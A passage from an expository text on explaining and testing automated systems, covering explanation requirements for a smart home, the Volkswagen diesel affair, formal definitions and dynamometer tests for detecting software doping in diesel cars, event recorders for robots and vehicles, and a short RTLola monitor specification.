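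The definitions suggest that an explainability requirement should specify what must be explained (the explanandum), to which group, when and in what form, and include an acceptance test. For a detour around an accident, a designer might require that the map display an accident symbol at least one kilometre before the exit, and that 18 of 20 ordinary drivers be able to give the reason for the detour after a two-second glance. Any laboratory with a driving simulator could check whether a system meets this requirement.

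In the house with the three controllers, the blinds and the air conditioner had each warmed the room enough to open the window. The house needs an explanation requirement for each kind of reader. The requirements below are examples, and a real project would have to negotiate the numbers.

| Reader | Explanandum | Moment | Form | Acceptance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resident | Why the window opened while nobody was home | Within ten seconds of her asking | Two sentences on her phone, with more on request | After 30 seconds' reading, 16 of 20 residents correctly predict what the window would have done with the blinds closed, with the air conditioner running, and with both |
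| Repair engineer | Which reading, setting or fault made each device act | Within five minutes of connecting a laptop | One timeline for all devices, with thresholds, software versions and clock errors | 9 of 10 engineers find a planted fault within half an hour, and then a related one |
| Insurer | Whether a device failed, the resident's settings were to blame, or sound devices interfered with one another | Within two weeks of a claim | A two-page report with the evidence for each finding | Two claims handlers, working separately, each classify 18 of 20 staged cases correctly |
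| Court | Whether the window would have opened without a given maker's product, or without several of them, and how certain this is | On request, even years later | An expert's report, with the original record and the model of the room | A second expert reaches the same answers from the record and the model alone |

This message might pass the resident's test: "The window opened because the room was above 27 degrees. Either the open blinds or the switched-off air conditioner would have made it that warm on its own." The correct predictions are that the window would still have opened if only the blinds had been closed, would still have opened if only the air conditioner had been running, and would have stayed shut if the blinds had been closed and the air conditioner running. Someone who thought the sun was the only cause would get the first prediction wrong. Random guessing would get all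 three right one time in eight.

Bohlender and Köhl warn that if the log simply supplies the repair, an engineer may carry it out without understanding the bug. The engineer's test therefore includes a second fault.

These tests show whether people understand the message, but it must also be true. Leue and colleagues call an explanation good only if it is both correct and measurably helpful, and Speith (2023), in *Building Bridges for Better Machines*, lists both fidelity and comprehensibility as criteria. The designer should therefore also stage runs in which she knows what caused the system's behavior, and check whether the messages match those causes.

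The window controller cannot produce the message the resident requires, because it receives only the temperature. Leue and colleagues allow a separate system to give the explanation, so a central unit could produce the message if it had records from all three devices and a model of how the room heats up. The three manufacturers would have to agree to supply the data. It is better to discover this while writing the requirement than after the window has opened and the resident needs an explanation.

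### When people want an explanation

People's answers can mislead when designers fill in such a table by asking them what they want. In a survey described in *What's Happening* (2025), 21 of 30 participants felt uneasy when they could not understand an autonomous vehicle's behaviour, and 27 believed they would trust it significantly more if it could explain its actions. People tend to accept any explanation they are offered because they see no downside. *Identifying Explanation Needs* (Deters, Reinhardt and colleagues, 2025) discusses this tendency, which earlier researchers named the "why-not mentality". Open questions have a different drawback, because people must imagine what they might have wanted.

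Deters and colleagues tried to get around both problems by asking 66 people when they had needed an explanation while using their three most recent programs, and what they had done at that moment. From the answers they identified 17 kinds of behaviour and eight kinds of system event that may signal a need for explanation, as well as 14 emotions and physical reactions. For instance, several wrong passwords in a row suggest that the user needs help, whereas one is probably a typing error. The signals are self-reported and come from everyday software, so nobody yet knows how well they would work in a house. There, a resident repeatedly closing the window by hand could plausibly signal a need for explanation.

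In *When2Talk*, Hamid, Li and Liang (2026) used a virtual-reality headset to put 41 people in the passenger seat of a simulated driverless car. The passengers watched the road, did a counting task with regular breaks on a phone, or watched a video. Under one policy, the car announced every event immediately. Under the other, it announced an event at once, after 20 seconds or not at all, depending on how important the event was and what the passenger was doing. If the car announced an event under both policies, it used the same recording.

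Passengers found the selective policy more appropriate and much less of an interruption, but their trust did not differ between the two policies. The result supports being selective, but it doesn't show whether a car could make the selection itself, because the researchers chose the selective policy's responses by hand before the experiment. Both policies included explanations, so the lack of a difference in trust doesn't contradict the 27 people who expected explanations to increase their trust.

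*What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* (2025) reports that people who watched videos of autonomous driving strongly preferred to be able to ask follow-up questions. After learning that the car had changed lanes to avoid a vehicle behind it, one participant asked whether that vehicle had been too close, whether it had hit the car, and why the car had predicted a collision. Some of these questions arose only because the video had no rear view. All of these studies are surveys or laboratory experiments, and none followed people using their own car or home for months, long enough for the novelty of a machine that explains itself to wear off.

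### Choices and their costs

Explaining only on demand avoids interrupting people, and each request is evidence that someone needs an explanation. Deters and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which every part of a program had an explanation ready and the researchers recorded which ones people opened. Writing every explanation in advance is impractical for a large system. People also have to notice something to ask about, and a passenger looking at her phone may not. Unprompted explanations therefore make most sense when someone has to act or prepare, such as when a car can't stop at the agreed place.

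An explanation before the action gives people a chance to prevent it. If the resident learns at noon that the window is about to open, she can keep it shut. But the system has to predict its own behaviour and that of neighbouring systems, so it will sometimes announce things that never happen. After the action, the system has the whole trace and can give a better-founded reason, but that reason may come too late to be useful. An explanation during the action draws attention away from the action itself, and Chazette and colleagues list distraction in critical situations as a safety risk.

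The right length also depends on the circumstances. Deters and colleagues recommend brief, essential explanations in hectic situations and allow longer ones in calm settings. But Bohlender and Köhl note that an explanation must contain at least the information needed for understanding, which sets a minimum length and therefore a minimum reading time. "The room was too hot" is short and true, but it would fail the resident's test because it mentions neither the blinds nor the air conditioner. The preference for follow-up questions suggests giving a short answer first and details on request. This requires the system to keep records for questions that most people will never ask.

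### Two objections

The Dagstuhl group anticipated the objection that defining explanation by understanding only replaces one unclear term with another. It conceded that "understanding" is vague, but replied that the definition leads to a question that can be studied. Psychologists and cognitive scientists need to work with the people who will receive the explanation to find out what makes them understand, rather than leaving computer scientists to decide this themselves.

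This reply is only as good as the available tests of understanding. Langer and colleagues list several, such as asking people to predict what a system will do, describe how it works or draw it. Leue and colleagues go further and treat understanding as having certain abilities, which range from recognising content to designing it. But a person can have one of these abilities without another. A resident may predict the window's behaviour perfectly and not know which setting to change. In practice, the acceptance test therefore defines "understanding" for the project, and an easy test gives a weak definition. The objection still has some force for courts, which have no agreed test of whether a judge has understood a technical report.

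Others object that proven reliability matters more than explanation. People who use a lift want it to stop at the right floor and do not ask why it did. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before pharmacologists discovered how it works. On this view, a manufacturer should spend its money on testing its cars and proving them safe, even if the cars then cannot explain their decisions.

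Langer and colleagues distinguish two sides of a wish for safety. The substantial side is that the system is safe, and the epistemic side is that people can tell whether it is. Explanations always help with the second and often do nothing directly for the first. They can even do harm. Chazette and colleagues found reports of users who accepted a system's wrong suggestions because of the explanations that came with them. Experiments are needed to find out whether explanations help people on balance.

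But somebody has to establish that the system is reliable, and safety certifiers need to understand what the tests and proofs covered. Uber's software had no provision for people crossing away from a crosswalk, and a good record on roads without such pedestrians would not have revealed the gap. Reliability also describes many runs, whereas an insurer or a court asks about one, and they can't determine from a failure rate of one in a million whether the system failed in that run. And in the house, all three controllers could reliably do what their makers promised, and the window would still open when nobody was home.

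Explanation and reliability compete for money and engineers' time, though less than people who raise the objection assume. Leue and colleagues require that a system derive its explanations from provably correct models, which verification needs anyway. They admit that a model of the surroundings can never be completely correct, which limits both safety proofs and explanations. A manual may be explanation enough for a simple thermostat that has long worked well. The case for more explanation is strongest where products from several makers interact and nobody has proved anything about the combination. The first obstacle to both proof and explanation there is the lack of a written specification for the combination.

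## Stating the intended behaviour and testing against it: the diesel case

When the homeowner asks why the window opened, she assumes it should have stayed shut. The maker of controller V could reply that the room was warmer than 27 degrees, so the window worked as intended. They disagree about what counts as normal, and they cannot settle that by consulting a log. Somebody has to state the intended behaviour before anyone can ask why a system departed from it.

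Manufacturers rarely publish their specifications, and a specification does not help if the manufacturer wanted the unwelcome behaviour, as in the diesel affair. That affair prompted Hermanns and several colleagues to work out how outsiders can state what a product should do, and test whether it does, without seeing its code.

### The diesel affair

In September 2015, US authorities showed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected the official emissions test. The cars kept their emissions of nitrogen oxides (NOx), which damage health, within the legal limit during the test but emitted far more on the road. Volkswagen admitted that the software was in 11 million vehicles, and by July 2026 the affair had cost it more than 32 billion euros in fines and compensation, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Bilprodusenter vant første runde i stor diesel-rettssak*.

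Criminal proceedings over the diesel affair are still under way. In May 2025, a court in Braunschweig convicted four former Volkswagen managers of fraud. The former head of diesel engine development received four and a half years in prison, and the court put the damage at about 2.1 billion euros (inSüdthüringen's *VW-Abgasskandal*). Their appeal is still pending. The last of the large Braunschweig trials opened more than eleven years after the affair came to light, with six defendants and hearings planned until December 2028 (the news agency report *Noch ein VW-Dieselprozess*). The court has halted the case against Martin Winterkorn, Volkswagen's chief executive at the time, because of his health, and he denies any criminal responsibility. In Germany, the sentence against Rupert Stadler, the former head of Audi, is final. He received a suspended prison term and had to pay 1.1 million euros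 (cash.ch's *Dritter Prozess im VW-Dieselskandal mit fünf Angeklagten*).

Software could detect the test because the test never varied. At the time, the European Union used a single speed profile, the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), which lasts 1,180 seconds and consists of four identical urban sections and a faster one for country roads. A driver follows it on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers on which the wheels turn while the car stands still. The rules also fixed the test conditions, including a cooling period of 6 to 36 hours at 20 to 30 °C beforehand. Ordinary driving hardly ever matches this pattern, so a programmer needs only a few conditions to recognise the test. In *Doping Tests for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Biewer, D'Argenio and Hermanns (2019) consider this the central weakness of the rules, since the test covered only a tiny part of what a car can do on the road. Regulators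 have since added tests on public roads and introduced a more realistic laboratory cycle, but that cycle is also a single fixed profile.

### Doping and bugs

*Facets of Software Doping* (Barthe, D'Argenio and colleagues, 2016) calls software doped if its manufacturer has hidden a function in it that deliberately favours some party against the interest of the user or society. Its simplest example is a printer that rejects a compatible ink cartridge from another brand. It also mentions phones that ran faster when they detected a benchmark program.

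A bug is a mistake that the manufacturer would want to correct, whereas doped software does what its manufacturer wants, and the dispute is over whether it should. Biewer and colleagues add that bugs are mostly small coding errors, while doping can run through a considerable part of a program. They also note that the manufacturer can find a bug before the product goes on sale, but doping is left for others to find afterwards, usually without access to the code. Ordinary verification is of little use against doping because a tool that compared a doped engine controller with the manufacturer's own specification would report no errors.

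Intention is part of this informal definition, but a test cannot measure it. After a software update, some iPhone 6 handsets stopped working if an unauthorised workshop had repaired them. The cause was a glitch, which Apple fixed, although the failure looked like a punishment for going elsewhere. Barthe and colleagues note that the same behaviour could have counted as doping if Apple's designers had intended it. They therefore leave intention out of their formal work, so a product that is labelled "doped" after testing may only have a bug.

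### The contract

*Is your software on dope?* (D'Argenio, Barthe and colleagues, 2017) starts with the printer, calling it clean if it prints any standard document the same way with any two compatible cartridges. Because the definition covers only standard documents, the manufacturer can still offer a new file format that only its own cartridges support.

This definition is too weak for diesel cars, as a toy example in the same paper shows. A controller reads the throttle position x, which lies between 0 and 2, and injects a dose of cleaning fluid into the exhaust. The NOx emissions are x³ divided by twice the dose. The official test covers throttle positions up to 1. An honest controller always injects x², so the car emits x/2. A doped controller injects x² up to position 1 but only x above it, so the car emits x²/2 there. At full throttle, the honest car emits 1 unit and the doped one emits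 2. The two controllers behave identically within the official test, so both satisfy a definition restricted to standard inputs.

The remedy is to extend the requirement to inputs near the standard ones, so that a small change in input should change the output only by a bounded amount. A *contract* defines this with five elements: the standard inputs, a distance dIn between inputs, a distance dOut between outputs, a tolerance κi for how far an input may be from a standard input before the requirement stops applying, and a tolerance κo for how far apart the two outputs may then be.

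D'Argenio and colleagues set κi to 2 and κo to 1 in the toy example and use plain differences as distances. The honest car's emissions always lie between 0 and 1, so no two differ by more than 1. The doped car emits 0.5 at throttle position 1 but emits 2 at position 2, and this difference of 1.5 breaks the contract.

A real car receives a new input every moment, so the definition has to cover whole sequences. A system is *robustly clean* if its outputs stay within κo of those in a standard run for as long as its inputs have stayed within κi of that run. Let i be a standard input sequence and i′ any other, let o and o′ be the corresponding outputs, and let i[j] be the input at step j. For a system that always reacts in the same way to the same inputs, the requirement is that for every step k:

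if dIn(i[j], i′[j]) ≤ κi for all j ≤ k, then dOut(o[k], o′[k]) ≤ κo.

The words "for all j ≤ k" mean that once a driver strays too far, the contract no longer applies for the rest of that run. This is reasonable because a burst of hard driving can leave the engine in a different state for minutes.

Many systems can react in more than one way to the same inputs, because of sensor noise or internal processes that the tester cannot see. For these systems, the definition requires every output possible in the standard run to have a counterpart within κo among the outputs possible in the deviating run, and vice versa, so that the system neither loses nor gains behaviour.

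Some contracts are impossible to keep. Suppose the standard inputs were steady speeds of 100 and 120 km/h, with emissions of 100 and 500 mg/km, and the tolerances were 15 km/h and 180 mg/km. A car driven at 110 km/h is within tolerance of both speeds, so it would have to emit at most 280 mg/km to match the slower run and at least 320 mg/km to match the faster one. Biewer and colleagues therefore require testers to check that a contract is satisfiable before they use it.

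### What passing and failing prove

A limit of 80 mg/km applies to each run separately, so a tester can check it by measuring the emissions of that run. To judge whether a run with 300 mg/km is robustly clean or doped, the tester also needs to know what the same car emits on the standard cycle. Computer scientists call a requirement that relates several runs of a system to one another a *hyperproperty*. A car that emits 1,000 mg/km wherever it goes is robustly clean, because "clean" here means free of doping, not low in emissions.

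Passing a test never proves that a car is clean, because infinitely many speed profiles lie within 15 km/h of the standard one and a tester can drive only a few. Systems that can react differently to the same input pose a more fundamental problem. To show that such a system has lost a behaviour, the tester would have to show that a certain output can no longer occur, but an output that did not occur in a hundred runs may still occur in the next.

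Biewer and colleagues' algorithm repeatedly sends the system an input or reads an output, and reports a failure if the contract does not permit that output. They prove only that a robustly clean system passes every test the algorithm can produce. A failed test therefore shows that a system is not robustly clean, but a system may still be doped even if it passes them all.

The proof assumes that the testers know everything the system can do on the standard inputs, so a failed test is conclusive only if the recorded baseline is complete. If a car sometimes emits 400 mg/km on the standard cycle but the testers happened to record a run with 180 mg/km, a later run with 500 mg/km would fail with κo set to 180 mg/km. That run is 320 mg/km above the recorded baseline but only 100 mg/km above what the car can emit on the standard cycle.

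### A Nissan van on the rollers

In 2019, Biewer and colleagues applied the method to a Nissan NV200 Evalia with a 1.5-litre Renault diesel engine. The van reduces NOx by feeding exhaust gas back into the engine through a software-controlled valve. This can reduce engine power, especially at higher speeds, so a manufacturer has a motive to use it sparingly outside the test. The testers fixed the van on a dynamometer and attached a portable measuring device to the exhaust. They chose a contract with the NEDC as the only standard input, κi at 15 km/h and κo at 180 mg/km. The input distance was the difference in speed at each second, and the output was the average NOx per kilometre over the whole cycle.

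They report two variations. In one, the driver accelerated at 1.5 instead of 0.94 metres per second squared at one point in each urban section. In the other, the target speed was the NEDC speed plus 5·sin(0.5t) km/h, where t is the time in seconds, but never below zero. The target therefore rose and fell by up to 5 km/h around the NEDC speed, repeating about every 12.6 seconds.

| | Standard cycle | Harder acceleration | Sine wave |
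|---|---|---|---|
| Largest speed difference from the standard run | – | under 15 km/h | under 14 km/h |
| Carbon dioxide | 189 g/km | 186 g/km | 182 g/km |
| NOx | 180 mg/km | 204 mg/km | 584 mg/km |
| NOx above the standard run | – | 24 mg/km | 404 mg/km |
| Verdict (κo = 180 mg/km) | – | pass | fail |

Both variations are valid tests because their speeds stayed within 15 km/h of the standard run. The contract allowed up to 180 + 180 = 360 mg/km of NOx. The run with harder acceleration stayed well below that limit, and the sine run exceeded it by 224 mg/km. The van emitted more than three times as much NOx on the sine cycle as on the standard one. It cannot have burned more fuel, because it produced slightly less carbon dioxide per kilometre.

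The testers had only one van and report only one drive of each cycle. They chose the tolerances themselves, and neither Nissan nor Renault had agreed to them. For these measurements κo makes little difference, because any value from 24 to just under 404 gives the same two verdicts. The choice of κi matters more. The sine wave accounts for only 5 km/h of the deviation, and the rest came from a human driver's errors, so with a κi of 10 km/h probably neither run would have counted.

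A more serious worry is that the baseline may be wrong. The van's documentation gives 60.8 mg/km, about a third of what the testers measured on the standard cycle. Biewer and colleagues suspect a lack of calibration and of the fine-tuning that manufacturers do for official tests. The driver also missed the prescribed speed by up to 9 km/h, while the official procedure tolerates 2 km/h. Even if 60.8 mg/km were the right baseline, the two variations would exceed it by 143 and 523 mg/km, and the verdicts would stay the same.

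The contract's measure of distance is also questionable, because it compares speeds and ignores acceleration, which strongly affects NOx. At its steepest, a wave of 5 km/h adds 0.7 metres per second squared, three quarters of the standard acceleration that the other variation replaced. Some increase in NOx would therefore be expected even without cheating software. The contract can't determine whether physics accounts for a factor of three, so engine specialists would have to judge that.

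### Drivers who are a few seconds late

Comparing speeds second by second can invalidate a test run because the driver accelerates slightly late. At 1.5 metres per second squared, a car gains 5.4 km/h every second, so a driver who starts three seconds late is 16 km/h too slow for a while. This breaks the input tolerance. The run no longer counts, and the car passes by default, however much it emitted.

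*Conformance Relations and Hyperproperties for Doping Detection in Time and Space* (Biewer, Dimitrova and colleagues, 2020) adds a tolerance τ for timing. Two runs are close if every moment in each run has a match in the other, at most τ seconds earlier or later, at which the speed differs by no more than the permitted amount. This comparison ignores the order of events within the time window, so the paper also defines a stricter version that preserves that order. For longer or rearranged cycles, the contract specifies which part of the new cycle corresponds to which part of the old one.

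In November 2020, the researchers tested an NV200 again, this time with the preparation and temperature control that the official procedure requires. Two standard runs averaged 182 mg/km, almost the same as in 2019 and more than double the legal limit of 80 mg/km. This makes a simple measuring error in the first baseline less likely, although the testers again used a portable device. They then drove three new cycles twice each. One rearranged the parts of the urban sections, one consisted of two NEDCs in a row, and one was the sine cycle. For the double cycle, which gives a separate result for each half, the table shows the result from the second half.

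| Run | NOx (mg/km) | Above 182 | Largest speed difference, second by second | Verdict without timing tolerance | Verdict with 2 or 3 seconds' tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rearranged, first drive | 392 | 210 | 16 km/h | does not count | fail |
| Rearranged, second drive | 316 | 134 | 11 km/h | pass | pass |
| Double, first drive | 382 | 200 | 15 km/h | fail | fail |
| Double, second drive | 408 | 226 | 25 km/h | does not count | fail |
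| Sine wave, first drive | 483 | 301 | 18 km/h | does not count | fail |
| Sine wave, second drive | 632 | 450 | 13 km/h | fail | fail |

Without a timing tolerance, three of the six runs do not count because of the driver. With a tolerance of two seconds, or three seconds for the rearranged cycle, all six count and five fail.

The double cycle is the most informative test. Its two halves prescribe the same speeds, but emissions rose from 229 mg/km in the first half to 382 in the second on one drive, and from 207 to 408 on the other. The engine was warm by the second half, and Biewer and colleagues point out that common cleaning techniques work better in a warm engine. They conclude that the rise has no physical explanation, and that software could easily produce it with a timer that runs out after 1,180 seconds. The rearranged cycle supports the same conclusion, since emissions stayed near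 the usual level during the altered urban part and rose in the country-road part, which the testers had not changed.

"No physical explanation" is a strong claim for so few drives. The same paper mentions that such cleaning systems can go through internal regeneration phases, which seem random from outside. One such phase could spoil a run, though it would be a coincidence if this happened in the second half both times. Repeated drives of the same cycle also differed, by 76 mg/km for the rearranged cycle and 149 mg/km for the sine cycle. With that much variation, an excess of 200 or 210 over a threshold of 180 is weak evidence. The excess of 450 is much harder to dismiss, but it comes from the sine cycle, where the researchers concede that physics may explain part of the increase.

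### Searching for violations, and testing on the road

The testers picked all these cycles by hand, with advice from automotive engineers. Biewer, Baum and colleagues (2023), in work whose journal version followed in 2025, let a program look for cycles on which a car is likely to fail. They also develop a finer kind of contract that D'Argenio and colleagues had proposed earlier. Robust cleanness allows the full κo even if the input hardly differs from the standard, and it demands nothing once the input is outside κi. *Func-cleanness* replaces both tolerances with a function f, so that the permitted output difference depends on the input difference:

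dOut(o[k], o′[k]) ≤ f(dIn(i[k], i′[k])).

In the toy controller example, the honest car emits x/2 at throttle position x, so its emissions never change by more than half the change in throttle, and it satisfies the contract f(d) = d/2. The doped car emits 0.5 at position 1 and 0.72 at position 1.2. This difference of 0.22 exceeds the 0.1 that the contract allows, so the car fails just outside the official range. Under the earlier contract with κo = 1, it fails only above position 1.41. However, using f means somebody has to justify a whole function instead of two numbers. Biewer and colleagues also use func-cleanness in a monitor that alerts human overseers to possibly unfair decisions about people.

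For the cars, the search uses robust cleanness. It starts from a speed profile within κi of the NEDC and changes it at random. For each profile it computes a margin, which is κo minus the difference between the emissions on that profile and on the NEDC. A negative margin is a violation. The search keeps any change that makes the margin smaller. It may also keep a change that makes the margin larger, with a probability that falls as the margin grows, because otherwise it could get stuck.

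Such a search needs hundreds or thousands of runs, far too many for a real car, so the researchers built a predictor from ordinary driving data. They made six trips on public roads in two Audi A6 diesels, registered in 2020 and 2021. They recorded the trips with LolaDrives, a phone app that reads data from the car's diagnostic port and checks the trip with a monitor written in the language RTLola. The app gives private drivers a low-cost version of the official road test. The NOx limit in that test was 168 mg/km for cars registered up to 2020 and 120 mg/km for later ones. The 2020 Audi had already failed such a road test.

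A road test of this kind applies a fixed limit to a single trip, so it needs no standard run and can catch a car whose emissions are too high everywhere. But the app has to rely on the car's own readings, which a manufacturer prepared to cheat on emissions could also falsify. The testers of the Nissan measured at the exhaust pipe instead.

The program predicts the NOx for any second of driving by averaging the NOx recorded at similar speeds and accelerations during the trips. It predicts 86 mg/km on the NEDC for the 2020 car and 9 mg/km for the 2021 car. The researchers set κo to the gap between the road limit and the laboratory limit of 80 mg/km, which is 88 mg/km for the 2020 car and 40 mg/km for the 2021 car. For the 2020 car, the search found a cycle with predicted emissions of 182 mg/km. The margin is 88 − (182 − 86) = −8, a narrow violation. For the 2021 car, the worst cycle found in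 a hundred searches had predicted emissions of 11 mg/km, which gives a margin of 40 − (11 − 9) = 38.

The researchers left driving the two cycles for later, and nobody has reported doing it, so the violation is still a prediction. The predictor is crude. It treats accelerations as similar if they differ by up to 2 metres per second squared, which is more than the difference between gentle cruising and the hard acceleration in the Nissan test, so it effectively averages over most of the ways people drive at a given speed. It also has no memory, so it could not reproduce a device that switches the cleaning off after 1,180 seconds. The procedure the researchers propose around it is more promising. It consists of recording normal use, learning a model, searching the model for a violation, driving the cycle that the search finds, and improving the model if the prediction was wrong.

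### What a failed test explains

A failed doping test gives investigators something specific to explain. For the Nissan, they can ask why the van emitted 584 mg/km on the sine cycle when the contract allowed 360. Before the test, they had only a suspicion that something was wrong with diesel cars in general.

The tests also narrow down the possible causes if each cycle differs from the standard in only one respect. Both halves of the double cycle use the same speeds, so the rise in emissions must depend on something else, such as time, temperature or the state of the cleaning system. Narrowing the causes further requires examining the system's internals. Biewer and colleagues regard their method as a complement to analysing the program code, which can reveal the mechanism but requires access that manufacturers seldom grant.

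Even knowing the mechanism would not show whether anyone meant to cheat, which can decide a legal case. In July 2026, the High Court in London ruled on 20 sample vehicles from several manufacturers, including Nissan and Renault, who deny designing their systems to get round the tests. According to Dawn's *Carmakers win first round in lawsuits over diesel emissions* (2026), the judge held that a device is a "defeat device" only if its purpose is to make the emissions control work differently when it senses the test cycle. She rejected most of the main allegations. The claimants' lawyers say this definition is much narrower than the one used elsewhere in Europe and may appeal. Under the London definition, a car can fail every doping test in this section and still contain no defeat device, because robust cleanness concerns only exhaust emissions.

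A test on the rollers also cannot identify who made the decision. The prosecutors in Braunschweig accuse former managers of knowing about the software and letting production continue. To prove that, they need evidence of what each manager knew between 2006 and 2015, which measurements of a car cannot provide.

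## Building in records, monitors and explanation models

The engineers who tested the Nissan could measure its emissions, but they had to guess what the software was doing when the emissions rose. The manufacturer could have built in a record of the software's activity. Explaining a product's behaviour requires such a record, a monitor that detects departures from the specification at run time, and a model that links recorded events to their reasons. Outsiders can rarely add these later, because most of the data never leaves the manufacturer's components.

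### What to write down

In the house with the three controllers, T's log contained only "air conditioner off", without the reason. A more useful entry might read:

> 12:00:04 (clock error under 0.1 s); price received 41 cents, limit 35 cents; manual switch untouched; action: off; rejected: half power, because price more than 5 cents over limit; software 2.3

The price and the limit explain the action, and the state of the switch rules out manual operation. An engineer can see from the rejected option that a milder action was available and why the program rejected it. She needs the version number to repeat the decision with the same software, and the clock error to know whether she can trust the order of events on different devices. A central recorder could timestamp all three devices' messages with a single clock, but the timestamps would include any network delay.

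Storage is not an obstacle in a house. The entry takes about 200 bytes. The simulated homes in the Helion study averaged 25 events a day, and at that rate a year's log would need less than 2 MB.

Suppose a car records 200 internal signals, such as speed and brake pressure, 100 times a second at 4 bytes each, and has eight cameras that each take 30 pictures a second, with 2 million pixels at 1.5 bytes a pixel. The signals take up 200 × 100 × 4 = 80,000 bytes a second, or 288 MB an hour. The pictures take up 8 × 30 × 2,000,000 × 1.5 = 720 MB a second, or about 2.6 TB an hour, which is 9,000 times as much data as the signals. A one-terabyte drive could hold the signals from nearly 3,500 hours of driving but only 23 minutes of uncompressed pictures.

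The car's records limit what an investigator can replay. With the original pictures, she can rerun the whole program and see how it arrives at its labels. If the car kept only the signals and a list of detected objects, she has to start the replay after the labelling. She can then test whether the car would have braked for a "pedestrian", but she can't find out why the software took the pedestrian for a vehicle. A sensible compromise is to keep signals and object lists for every trip, and pictures, which take up 21.6 GB per thirty seconds, only for short periods around notable events.

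Compressing pictures saves a lot of space, but it alters them slightly, and a neural network may then label them differently. *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes a method that decides how much to compress each piece of driving data by weighing its value against the storage space it needs. This is difficult because nobody knows a picture's value until someone has a question about it.

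### Recorders in cars

Many cars already carry a recorder. *Data Authorisation and Validation in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) distinguishes two kinds. An event data recorder keeps data from a few seconds before and after a crash, including speed and brake status. A data storage system for automated driving continuously records whether the driver or the automated system is in control. Together they can show who was driving and how fast, but not why an automated system failed to brake.

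A car's records may not even show whether any automation was switched on. According to *Methods to Estimate Advanced Driver Assistance System Penetration Rates* (2024), most new cars in the United States had an event data recorder, but the rules at the time did not require it to store this information. Manufacturers also had their own, often complicated, ways of reading out the data. The paper suggests using a simple USB port under the dashboard instead.

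The event that starts the recording matters as much as the list of signals. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024) warns that a recorder triggered by an event such as an airbag going off may capture too little about collisions and near misses with pedestrians and cyclists. A car that hits a pedestrian may hardly slow down, and a near miss involves no impact. A crash trigger also would not have helped in San Francisco, where Waymo's cars caused trouble by standing still. A recorder there should have saved the reasons for every stop longer than two minutes.

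*Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) reports that a typical flight recorder holds 17 to 25 hours of data, while one in a car may hold as little as 30 seconds. The longer record helped the Lion Air investigators because it included earlier flights. A 30-second recording would have captured the dive but not the first appearance of the fault.

### The ethical black box

In *The case for an ethical black box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed the equivalent of a flight recorder for robots, which would continuously store sensor readings and the robot's internal status. They argued that it would be critical to discovering how and why a robot caused an accident, and therefore to establishing who was accountable.

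*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) later set out a draft standard for the recorder. The recorder holds a fixed number of records and overwrites the oldest when it is full. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so recording cannot disturb the robot. Each record carries the recorder's time and the robot's time, in case the two clocks differ. It can also hold sensor values, motor positions, sound clips, camera pictures, the user's commands, and a code for the robot's decision with a reason in words. In the draft's example, a wheeled robot turns left and the recorded reason is "obstacle detected".

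But the draft standard makes the reason for a decision optional, along with the decision itself and all the sensor values. A record containing only times, its own length and a checksum would comply, yet be useless to an investigator. Robots differ too much for one compulsory list of sensors, but the standard could at least require a reason wherever a record is supposed to include a decision.

The suggested recording rate suits slow machines. The draft's default is to store movements and short-range sensor readings every two seconds and pictures every ten. Uber's car was travelling at 39 miles per hour at the time of the crash, or 35 metres every two seconds. Its software changed the label or the prediction four times between 2.6 and 1.2 seconds before the impact, and a recorder sampling every two seconds would have recorded at most one of these states.

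The draft's checksum also gives little protection against tampering. It uses a non-cryptographic function, which reveals accidental damage, but anybody who alters a record can compute a new checksum to match. *In-vehicle data recording, storage and access management in autonomous vehicles* (2018) recommends pairing the recorder with its vehicle and signing the stored data, so a forger would need a secret key. A signature does not help if the recorder is destroyed, so *Blockchain-inspired Event Recording System for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) proposes a shared record in place of a single recorder. Neither measure can stop a manufacturer that holds the key from signing a false reason.

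### A staged accident

Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024), in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, tested such a recorder on an exoskeleton, a powered frame that helps its wearer lift things. In February 2024, volunteers acted out a warehouse scenario in which the wearer, "Paul", got into a scuffle with a colleague, who fell and hurt his back. Paul then kept working without a supervisor, and a box fell on his face when the exoskeleton stopped responding. Two investigators who had not seen the events interviewed the volunteers and read the log, which recorded 12 values every second.

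They could not establish whether Paul had pushed his colleague. The log showed no arm movement at the time, which was evidence against a push, but the recorder had no readings of Paul's muscle activity because of an unplanned fault. They were much more confident about the second accident. All the values in the log had dropped to zero, so they concluded, correctly, that the exoskeleton had lost power. The organisers had disconnected it.

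Winfield and colleagues call the zeros clear and unambiguous evidence of the power loss. But a broken recorder could also produce zeros, and their paper includes a recommendation to remove this ambiguity with a "heartbeat", a regular entry showing that the robot is switched on and working. The investigators also found the muscle data hard to understand and wanted a tool to plot or replay them. They read the log after the interviews and later thought that reading it first would have led to better questions, although they worried that a log can mislead because it is persuasive but incomplete. This was a single staged event with two investigators, so it can reveal weaknesses in a recorder but not how often a case can be solved with one.

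### Privacy and retention

A log kept to explain the house's decisions also reveals the habits of the people who live there. Anyone who reads the entries for blinds, windows and heating can work out when the owner gets up and when she is away. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) left for further research what a robot's black box must record, how often and over what period, and how to keep the data private. A cautious designer would store the log in the house, encrypt it, and overwrite it after a few weeks.

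Overwriting records conflicts with the requirement, in the table of readers above, that a court be able to get an answer years later. The system can meet this requirement by copying the relevant hours to permanent storage whenever something goes wrong, but it first has to detect the problem.

### How a monitor reaches a verdict

A run-time monitor does this by checking incoming data against a specification. RTLola, the monitoring language that the LolaDrives app uses, treats each sensor as a *stream*, an endless sequence of values. The engineer defines new streams by equations, which the monitor evaluates again whenever new data arrive. A *trigger* is a true-or-false stream that raises an alarm when it becomes true. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2025) introduce the language in *A Tutorial on Stream-based Monitoring*. In its notation, a small specification for the house could look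 like this:

```
input room : Float
input blinds_open : Bool
input ac_off : Bool
input window_open : Bool
input home : Bool

output warmer := room > room.offset(by: -1).defaults(to: room)
output opened := window_open && !window_open.offset(by: -1).defaults(to: false)

trigger blinds_open && ac_off && warmer && !home "Two devices are heating the empty house"
trigger opened && !home "Window opened while nobody was home"
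```

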